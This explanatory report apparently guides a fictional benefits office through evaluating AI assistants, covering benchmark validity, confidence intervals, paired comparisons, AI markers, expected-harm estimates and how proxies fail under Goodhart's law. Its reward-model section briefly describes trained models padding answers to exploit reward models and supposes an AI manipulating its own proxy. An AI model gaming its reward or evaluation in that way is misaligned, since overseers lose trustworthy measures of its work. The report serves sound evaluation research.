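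The office can test the benchmark's ranking before relying on it. It picks one assistant each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking and follows up conversations with each to see which solves the most problems. If the bottom assistant does, the benchmark is no use even for the shortlist. If all three finish in the order the benchmark ranked them, that is weak support for the ranking, since three assistants would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

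### What official guidance asks for

NIST sets out a selection procedure in AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run tests, but NIST also invited comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists who read the results.

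*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), an article in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, reports that under the draft, evaluators should start by defining their objective, including the construct they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should then document what each candidate benchmark measures and whether it matches the objective directly or is only a proxy. When they report results, they should qualify their claims and not extend them beyond what the benchmark covers.

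Smith also reports NIST's view that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time, and are less suited to tasks that are subjective, that change, or that people and AI carry out together. In the invented office, benefit rules change every year, and the office's goal depends on how well the assistant hands difficult cases to staff, which a benchmark that tests the assistant alone cannot measure.

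NIST released AI 800-2 as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but no final version seems to have come out by early December. When the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance in July, it linked to the January draft. NIST has since published a separate draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which SI stands for "super intelligence", numbers that draft SP 2400-801, which belongs to a different series. The final AI 800-2 might therefore also appear under another number. Until the final version is published, an institution that cites AI 800-2 in a contract should give the date of the version it means.

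The network's document builds on the NIST draft, which goes into more detail, and gives outside evaluators a short sequence of steps for choosing among existing tests:

1. Survey the public benchmarks, and write down what each should measure and how that relates to the objective.
2. Compare each benchmark's claim with the way its developers built and validated it, and read test items by hand where possible.
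3. Record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, is related to it in theory, or predicts a later outcome.
4. Check that the items are neither too easy nor too hard, and look for a sound baseline, such as human performance on the same items.
5. Examine the number and variety of items, and the risk of contamination (the presence of test items in a model's training data).
6. Consider the cost, whether the test works with different systems, and whether others have published results on it.

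The third step is the most useful for a buyer because each answer requires different evidence. If a benchmark measures the construct directly, the evaluator must show that its items cover the relevant tasks in a realistic format. If the benchmark is related to the construct only in theory, experts must explain the connection and support it with real cases. The office's public benchmark is in this second group. It would move to the third group only if someone showed that assistants with higher scores solve more claimants' problems.

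The network's guidance does not cover building a new test, interpreting the results, or testing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. An office that works through all six steps may find that no public benchmark fits, and it will then have to design its own test with help from elsewhere.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a separate requirement for developers. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. The network notes that an appendix to the code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most powerful models, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result comes from the model and not from a fault in how evaluators ran the test. Reproducibility means that another team can repeat the test and get the same result.

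These are sensible demands, but a reproducible evaluation could still measure the wrong construct. The chapter also concerns large-scale risks, so a developer that meets its demands has not shown that its model gives good advice on housing support. The office still has to ask its own questions about content and outcomes.

### The office chooses its metric

Even the right test can be scored in more than one way. The network gives the example of a tool that screens job applicants. An employer who fears missing strong candidates should look at recall, the share of all strong candidates that the tool selects, while one who wants to avoid interviewing weak candidates should look at precision, the share of selected candidates who are strong. The office chooses recall to measure how well the assistant spots claimants who need a member of staff, because an unnecessary handover takes a few minutes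 but a missed one can cost a claimant money. It also tracks precision, since an assistant could achieve perfect recall by passing everyone to staff, which would make it useless.

The office uses the 200 conversations it followed up to compare four candidates for its main metric. For each candidate, it compares how often claimants got a solution when the metric was favorable with how often they got one when it was unfavorable. If the metric is useful, the first rate is much higher than the second.

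| Candidate metric (invented figures) | Solved after a good sign | Solved after a bad sign | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation closed without staff | 84 of 140 (60%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | −20 |
| Claimant clicked "this helped" | 70 of 100 (70%) | 62 of 100 (62%) | +8 |
| No further contact about the problem within 30 days | 104 of 130 (80%) | 28 of 70 (40%) | +40 |
| Expert marked the advice correct | 115 of 125 (92%) | 17 of 75 (23%) | +69 |

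The button predicts whether the advice was right little better than a guess would, probably because claimants click it before they know. Further contact is easy to count and much more informative. But a metric based on it would also record claimants who give up as successes, because they make no further contact either, and the frontline advisers had warned that people with limited English often give up.

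Expert marking matches the goal best, but not perfectly. In ten conversations, the expert approved the advice but the claimant's problem remained unsolved. The caseworker finds that in most of these, the claimant did not understand the letter they had to send. In 17 others, the advice was wrong but the claimant found the right answer elsewhere. So the experts measure the accuracy of advice well, and accuracy accounts for most, but not all, of what the office wants.

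This comparison needs two precautions. The experts must not see the caseworker's findings before they mark a conversation, or their marks will agree with the outcomes simply because they already know what the outcomes were. The office should also confirm the winning metric on new conversations, because part of the winner's lead over several candidates is usually luck. Luck is a small concern with four candidates and a gap this wide, but it would be a large one if a supplier had tried forty metrics and advertised the best.

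The office adopts expert marking as its routine metric, provided that its experts agree closely enough with one another, and keeps the slower follow-up as a check on the marking. It cannot judge whether the assistant is good enough until it can compare the 66% of problems solved in the trial with the figure for its present service. The caseworker is therefore following up 200 conversations that staff handled without the assistant, using the same definition of "solved".

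## Working out how much a score can tell you

The assistant in the invented office's trial solved 66% of claimants' problems in a sample of 200 conversations, and another 200 would have given a slightly different figure. Before the office compares assistants with each other or with its staff, it has to work out how far each score could be from the figure it would get by checking every conversation.

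The usual tool is the standard error, which describes how much a score typically varies from one random sample to the next. If experts mark n items right or wrong and a share p is right, the formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The range from 1.96 standard errors below a score to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval. If evaluators drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of them would contain the true figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score, which AI developers seldom did at the time.

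The office now tests a second assistant with 400 questions from old case files. The office's experts mark 376 answers correct, or 94%. The standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 400), about 1.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 94% plus or minus 2.3 points.

For the trial's 66%, the margin is 6.6 points. The staff's figure will come from another 200 conversations, so it will be uncertain too. The standard error of a difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which gives a margin of about 9 points for the difference between staff and the assistant. If staff turn out to have solved 74%, the office could not rule out that the two are equally good. Halving the margin would take four times as many conversations.

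### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that the items are independent, but the office's 400 questions are not. They come from 80 case files with five questions each, and an assistant that misunderstands a claimant's situation will probably get several questions in that file wrong.

The within-group correlation, written ρ, measures how closely the results in a group go together. At 0, knowing one result does not help to predict the others, and at 1, all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. For equal groups of m items, the standard error grows by this factor:

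√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is √2.2, or about 1.5, which raises the office's margin from 2.3 to 3.5 points. The 400 answers the experts marked give the same precision as 400 ÷ 2.2, or 182, independent ones. One question from each of 400 files would have kept the margin at 2.3 points.

Correcting the standard error for questions that share a passage makes a much larger difference on some tests than on others. In Miller's calculations for Anthropic's models, the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier how many separate passages or cases a test contains, as well as how many questions.

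### These questions, or all questions like them

People use the same score to judge both how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark and how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy.

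The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy are often similar, but their uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently next time, while generalised accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark's developers could have chosen other questions.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets a random 50 right and the other a random 52. If neither ever changes its answers, the second model certainly has higher benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on those 100 questions. But on a fresh set of 100, each model's score would typically change by about five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model would win again, and we can't tell from it whether the models differ in generalised accuracy.

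The office needs generalised accuracy, because claimants will ask questions other than the 400 in its test. Benchmark accuracy would be enough if the assistant only had to answer the 20 questions in a printed leaflet.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models, a standard statistical method in other fields. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, treating the questions as a sample from a larger set. It also separates differences between questions from a language model's inconsistency when it answers the same question again.

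NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%: word problems about tables, and questions about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem, but their success varied more from one table problem to another. The average alone would have hidden this difference. In a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so evaluators should not rely on such labels to balance a test.

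The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages, but they need more assumptions about the data. According to NIST, a simple average with its ordinary standard error is also valid for generalised accuracy, so an office with one test and a few assistants can use the simple average with the correction for groups.

### Comparing two assistants question by question

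Suppose a third assistant answers the same 400 questions and gets 356 right, or 89%. If the office treated the two results as separate samples, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of 5.7 points after the correction for groups, so the office could not say which assistant was better.

But both assistants answered the same questions, and difficult questions tend to lower both scores. In a paired comparison, the office looks only at the questions on which the two differ. The second assistant alone was right on 26 questions, and the third alone on 6. The standard error now depends on how the differences vary from question to question:

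√((32 ÷ 400 − 0.05²) ÷ 400) ≈ 1.4 points

With the same correction for groups, the margin is 4.0 points. The second assistant's lead is now larger than that, even though the office has marked no extra answers.

The gain can be larger still. Wang considers HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, and two models that each get about half of them right. If the scores are treated as separate samples, they would have to differ by 11 points to show a real difference between the models. Comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers to each question would typically reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

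A buyer can do this only if it has the result for every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish such results by default, since total scores also hide faulty questions. The office can require these results from every supplier that wants to bid.

### Small groups of claimants

Forty of the 400 questions, each from a different case file, use the wording of claimants with limited English. The assistant that scored 94% overall answered 30 of these correctly (75%), compared with 346 of the other 360 (96%). It made 10 of its 24 errors on this tenth of the questions.

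The margin on the 75% is 13 points. The gap between the two groups is too wide to be due to chance, so the office knows that the assistant serves these claimants worse, but not how much worse. Its accuracy for them could be 62% or 88%. The number of items needed for a chosen margin is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

For a margin of 5 points, the office needs about 290 questions from separate files, 250 more than it has. Planning for this when writing the test takes much less work than fixing a shortfall afterwards.

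The usual formula is also unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when every answer is right, because it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can calculate. For 30 right out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 86%, and for 40 out of 40, from 91% to 100%.

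### Errors that never appeared in the test

The office defines a severe error as advice that would cost a claimant an entire benefit, such as telling them to ignore an appeal deadline. None of the second assistant's 24 wrong answers was severe, but its rate of severe errors may still be above zero.

If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no severe errors in 400 independent answers would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%. The office can therefore rule out rates above 0.75% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. With one answer per conversation and 200,000 conversations a year, a rate of 0.75% would mean 1,500 severe errors a year.

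This shortcut, 3 divided by the sample size, is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as part of the regulatory requirements for drug safety. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had a liver problem, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

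The rule has two conditions that are easy to overlook. First, someone must have checked thoroughly for severe errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched for them. An expert who marks answers right or wrong without considering the consequences could miss a severe error. Second, the answers must be independent. If a severe error in one answer meant severe errors in all five answers about that case, the office would have only 80 independent tests, and the bound would rise to 3.75%, or 7,500 severe errors a year.

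Random testing is a slow way to rule out rare errors. To show that there are fewer than 20 severe errors a year, or 1 in 10,000 conversations, the office would need to test 30,000 answers and find no severe errors.

### Asking the same question again

AI models can give different answers to the same question. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and that an institution can work around failures only if it can predict them.

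Suppose two assistants answer ten questions five times each, and both get 80% of the answers right. One always gets the same eight questions right and the other two wrong, so the office can send questions of those two kinds to staff. The other gets every question right four times out of five, so the office cannot tell which claimants need help from staff.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference as outcome consistency. This is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeded on a given task. The predictable assistant scores 1 and the erratic one 0.36. A model that always fails would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. With five runs per task, it also overstates the consistency of erratic models. A model that succeeded at random half the time would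 score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Outcome consistency is one of the study's twelve metrics, which cover four qualities:

- Consistency is whether a model behaves the same way, and uses similar resources, each time.
- Robustness is whether it copes with technical faults, changed data formats and reworded requests.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks the rules for a task, and how badly.

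The current version of the study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, one more than the version the researchers described to NIST. They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. The models handled technical faults well, though many did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

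Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on the general tasks it had not become noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The office therefore cannot assume that an assistant will refer the cases it is about to get wrong to staff.

The study used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and developers have since released stronger models. The trends it found may not hold for the assistants on the office's list, but the office can copy the method by asking each question five times and in several wordings.

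Repeating each prompt a few times cannot establish that a model is safe. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested each prompt three times on each model and found no failures in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs. A model that fails on a prompt 60% of the time still has a 6% chance of passing all three tests.

Repeating questions cannot replace adding new ones. Under a simple assumption about how difficulty varies, Miller calculates that asking each question twice reduces the squared standard error by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds uncertainty.

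### When the marker makes mistakes

Expert marking is slow, so evaluators often use another AI model as the marker. Its mistakes do not average out as the number of answers grows. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI models judge 141 answers from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. In the paper's safety and political ideology tests, standard errors that left out such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included them.

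Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose checking an AI marker against a small set of answers that people have also marked. The check gives two rates: the detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the marker flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that it flags. Rearranging the relation behind their method gives an estimate of the true error rate:

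true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The office tries this with an AI marker, which flags 19 of the 24 wrong answers (79%) and 11 of the 376 right ones (2.9%). It then flags 8% of 10,000 new answers, so their estimated error rate is (8 − 2.9) ÷ (79 − 2.9), or about 6.7%.

Even without a correction for groups, the margin on this estimate is about 2.6 points, slightly wider than the 2.3 points from the experts' 400 answers. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two rates, which the office estimated from those same 400 answers, so marking 10,000 more with the AI has not made the result more precise. Feng and colleagues show that their method beats human marking alone only if the AI marker is accurate enough.

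### From a failure rate to expected harm

A test rarely has the same mix of questions as real use. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of real requests. They apply this method to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, using its refusal rates on a safety benchmark and category shares from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

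| Kind of harmful request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The model failed about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, but its expected number of failures on sexual content is about a thousand times as high. These refusal rates come from the appendix because a shorter table in the main text has the last two swapped. WildChat's users may not be typical, so Yu and colleagues present the results as rough comparisons, not forecasts.

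A model's score also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures under three definitions, the broadest of which includes gibberish. Gibberish made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS's answers and almost none of Gemma's, so the choice of definition can change how the two models compare.

Yu and colleagues also multiply by severity, the harm that one failure causes. In a worked example, they estimate that a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users might face copyright costs of roughly $10,000 a year. They use the typical court award, about $32,000. This step probably understates the expected cost, because a few enormous awards raise the average. They also had no figure for how many attempts to get around a model's safeguards concern copyright. Such an estimate is useful because anyone can see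 these assumptions and replace them.

The office applies the same method to the assistant that scored 94%. Its test had 100 questions on each of four topics, but some topics come up in real conversations far more often than others. Staff use past complaints to estimate the average loss to a claimant.

| Topic (invented figures) | Wrong in the test | Share of conversations | Expected wrong answers a year | Average loss | Expected loss a year |
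|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in circumstances | 12 of 100 | 45% | 10,800 | £40 | £432,000 |
| Housing support | 6 of 100 | 15% | 1,800 | £400 | £720,000 |
| Other questions about eligibility | 4 of 100 | 20% | 1,600 | £150 | £240,000 |
| Forms and opening hours | 2 of 100 | 20% | 800 | £5 | £4,000 |
| All | 24 of 400 | 100% | 15,000 | | £1,396,000 |

With the real mix of topics, the error rate is 7.5% instead of 6%. The expected number of wrong answers is 15,000 a year, but after the correction for groups, it could be from about 6,000 to 24,000. Changes in circumstances produce the most wrong answers, but housing support produces the largest losses, so a supplier with time to improve only one topic should choose housing support.

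The table leaves out severe errors because the test found none, but the office still cannot rule out 1,500 a year. If each one cost a claimant £5,000, they would cost £7.5 million, more than five times the total in the table. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

The office can reduce this uncertainty by focusing its tests on the topics where severe errors are most likely. Suppose they can occur only in conversations about appeals and deadlines, which make up 5% of the total, or 10,000 a year. If the assistant answers 400 new questions on those topics, each from a different case, without a severe error, the bound falls from 1,500 severe errors a year to 75, which is 0.75% of 10,000. This bound holds only if the office is right about where severe errors can occur, so its experts should still look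 for them in every other answer they mark.

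## Predicting how a proxy will fail under pressure

In the invented benefits office's trial, expert marks matched claimants' outcomes well, but no supplier had anything to gain from the marks. The match may weaken once a contract depends on them. The office can predict much of this weakening because proxies fail in a small number of ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

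| Mechanism | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors | The winner does worse on a fresh test, although nobody has changed anything |
| Extremal | Pressure pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds | The score keeps rising while separately recorded outcomes level off or fall |
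| Causal | The institution's own action changes the relationship between metric and goal | The metric moves after the action, but the outcome does not |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims changes their behaviour because of the metric | Scores rise soon after the reward is known, mostly among those who gain from it |

### Picking the best of ten

The regressional mechanism operates even when nobody behaves badly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the metric is the goal plus a random error. A supplier with a very high score probably has both a good product and a random error in its favour, so the product's quality is probably lower than the score suggests.

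Suppose the true quality of the ten assistants has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 percentage points, and the measurement error has one of 4. The squares of these figures, called variances, add up to 9 + 16 = 25, so the scores have a standard deviation of 5. With a normal distribution, the highest of ten values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore lead the average score by about 7.7 points. The share of that lead due to quality is:

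variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error) = 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36

So the winner's expected lead in quality is only 0.36 × 7.7, or 2.8 points. A developer who trains many versions of an AI model and keeps the highest scorer faces the same problem, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the same formula for AI training.

The winner is still the office's best choice, but promising the finance director an improvement of 7.7 points would be a mistake. Inviting 100 suppliers instead of ten would raise the winner's expected lead to 12.5 points on the score and 4.5 in quality, so the office would make a better purchase, but the score would overstate the improvement by more. Halving the error to 2 points with the original ten suppliers would reduce the expected lead on the score to 5.5 points but raise the lead in quality to 3.8.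 Using four times as many questions would halve the error, unless part of it is common to all the questions, such as a bias towards fluent prose.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest mechanism to correct, because Bayesian statistics provides a way to do it. Here, the correction is to multiply each supplier's lead by 0.36. The office can estimate the random part of the error by testing each assistant twice with different questions.

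### Long answers

The length of an AI model's answers can illustrate both the extremal and the causal mechanism. Many developers train assistants with a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. If longer answers were better in all the examples the reward model learned from, it will give high scores to long answers even where extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues observed trained models writing very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

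In an invented model of the extremal case, an answer L hundred words long has a usefulness of 10L − L². The office's trial contains answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, with usefulness 9, 16 and 21. The line 3 + 6L fits these figures to within one point. At 500 words the line predicts 33, but usefulness peaks there at 25. At 1,000 words the line predicts 63, but usefulness has fallen to 0.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because someone fitted too simple a relationship to a limited range of data. The relationship can also change at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for. *Embedded Agency* compares the extremal mechanism to extrapolation and warns that it is harder to anticipate than the regressional one. The office should therefore record the range of answer lengths and handover rates in its trial, because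 the trial provides little evidence about an assistant that leaves that range.

In the causal case, length never made answers better. Well-informed answers happened to be both longer and better, so training a model to write at length produces padding. Past answers may look the same in both cases, but the office can tell the cases apart by padding some answers without adding information and checking whether claimants do any better.

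The causal mechanism can operate even if everyone understands the original relationship correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which can slow the wind enough to invalidate the model their builders used to choose the site. The office could similarly undermine one of its rejected metrics, the share of claimants who make no further contact within 30 days. In the trial, 130 of 200 made no further contact, and 104 of those had their problem solved. Suppose the office tidies its website in a way that makes the contact form harder to find, so half of the other 70 no longer write in. The metric rises from 65% to 82.5%, but the number of solved problems stays at 132. The metric also becomes less informative, because the solved share among claimants who make no further contact falls from 80% to 72%.

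### When someone else does the pushing

The French colonial government in Hanoi paid people for each rat tail they delivered. As Braganza recounts in the University of Bonn interview, tailless rats, presumably left alive to breed, were soon running through the city, and some people set up rat farms. The tails stopped being evidence of dead rats once people could earn money from them.

Suppose one of the office's suppliers has £20,000 to spend on improving its assistant. It can gain two points by improving the assistant's real accuracy, or six by teaching it to write in the style the experts like. If the supplier chooses style, a rival that spends the same sum on accuracy falls four points behind and has a reason to choose style next time. Developers create the same problem when they train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark.

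An AI model could also manipulate its own proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

### Paying for a metric

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how people respond when an employer rewards only part of their work. It begins with the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. Both could be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

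Their formal example is a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's care or helpful advice. Suppose the job is worthless without care, and the builder has no preference between spending an hour on care and spending it on speed. Then the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for speed, even if the builder does not mind risk. A bonus would lead the builder to put all the hours into speed, whereas a builder on a fixed fee is willing to work a reasonable amount and divide the time as the owner wishes.

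Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why contracts for home renovation rarely reward punctuality, while contracts for commercial buildings often do, since commercial buyers can specify and check quality. Another possible reason they mention is that homeowners change their plans so often that a deadline would lapse.

The argument for a fixed fee weakens if the tasks support each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, rewarding the basic skills does less damage and may help. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be better to put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. The office could pay by results for answering questions about forms and opening hours, and pay a fixed fee for handling complicated cases. Chaigneau (2026) adds that a firm can safely use strong incentives on well-measured work if it hires managers who already care about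 the rest. A buyer can apply this to suppliers only if it has evidence of what they care about, such as their record with earlier clients.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that the best contract and how much it can achieve depend on how the metric relates to the employer's objective. With two tasks, that relationship can be drawn as an angle.

Let a₁ be the supplier's extra effort on accurate answers and a₂ its extra effort on handing difficult cases to staff. Negative values mean it cuts back. The office values both equally, so the goal is a₁ + a₂, with weights (1, 1). The metric has weights (m₁, m₂), and the supplier earns a bonus of b for each point on the metric. If its efforts cost ½(a₁² + a₂²), the supplier maximizes its profit by choosing a₁ = b × m₁ and a₂ = b × m₂. The goal therefore changes by b × (m₁ + m₂).

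| Metric weights | Extra effort on accuracy | Extra effort on handovers | Change in the goal | Angle between metric and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | b | 0 | +b | 45° |
| (1, −1) | b | −b | 0 | 90° |
| (1, −2) | b | −2b | −b | 108° |

With weights (1, 0), the net gain after the supplier's costs is b − b²/2, which peaks at ½ when b = 1. With a perfect metric, weighted (1, 1), the net gain could reach 1. In general, for angles up to 90° between the metric and the goal, the share of the possible gain achievable with the metric is the squared cosine of the angle. At 90°, a bigger bonus only makes the supplier work harder at something useless, and beyond 90° it does harm.

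The closure rate is a metric of the harmful kind, as the office found when it tied the supplier's fee to closures.

This calculation treats the two tasks as separate, so the supplier doesn't change its work on handovers if the metric leaves them out. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that tasks compete for the same attention. If the supplier has a fixed team, every hour it adds to accuracy is taken from handovers, and the harmless-looking weights (1, 0) produce the same result as (1, −1). Before offering a bonus, the office should therefore ask whether the supplier would hire more people or reassign the ones it has.

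*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) considers two properties of a metric, distortion and risk. Even a well-aligned metric is risky if it depends heavily on luck, and a cautious supplier will charge more to accept it. The advice to weaken incentives when a metric is distorted has exceptions. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) finds that more distortion can justify stronger bonuses when people also care about their careers and future targets.

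### The measured curve for reward models

Researchers can rarely watch a proxy fail from beginning to end, because they would need an enormous number of human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the need for these by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They used its scores, which they called gold scores, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels to serve as proxies.

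They then optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as the office picks the best of ten suppliers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself to raise the proxy score. The proxy score generally kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's:

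best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

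Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal mechanism. If random, normally distributed error were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising, just more slowly than the proxy score.

The experiment had no human judges, and its language models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, cite a 2024 study that found a similar rise and fall in training methods without a separate reward model. Their own work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

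√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

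These figures do not transfer to a benefits office, but the slow growth suggests that collecting more data gives little protection against strong pressure. Replacing the proxy may help more. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback delays the fall but does not reduce the regressional error.

### Why some proxies hold up

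The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that Goodhart's law applies to statistical proxies and not to direct measures of results. It points out that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which introduced modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have thought that every target ruins its measure. The number of smallpox cases, for example, remains a good measure even when a vaccination programme aims to reduce it. A reader replied that officials can only count the cases they detect, and could lower the number by testing less. A direct measure removes the doubtful link between proxy and goal, but people can still manipulate how results are recorded.

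How a proxy that is not direct fails under pressure depends largely on how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens to the goal as selection becomes stricter on a metric that equals the goal plus an error.

| Errors | Effect of stricter selection on the goal |
|---|---|
| Normal, with a normal goal | It keeps rising |
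| Exponential, with a limited range for the goal | It rises, then levels off |
| Power law (huge errors are far more common), with a limited range for the goal | It rises, then falls back to the average of an unselected group |
| Huge errors are most common where the goal is worst | It can fall without limit |

When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually takes both quality and luck, but when they follow a power law, it usually comes from one enormous error and is almost no evidence of quality. The office's marking errors average out over hundreds of questions, so huge errors in the overall score are rare unless a supplier discovers a trick that works on every question.

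A metric that correlates highly with its goal in a trial can still fail when it is optimized. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a metric that underestimated how much users' tastes would shift towards what they had already seen. The metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version that scored best on the metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. They present this as an illustration, not as proof that real systems behave this way.

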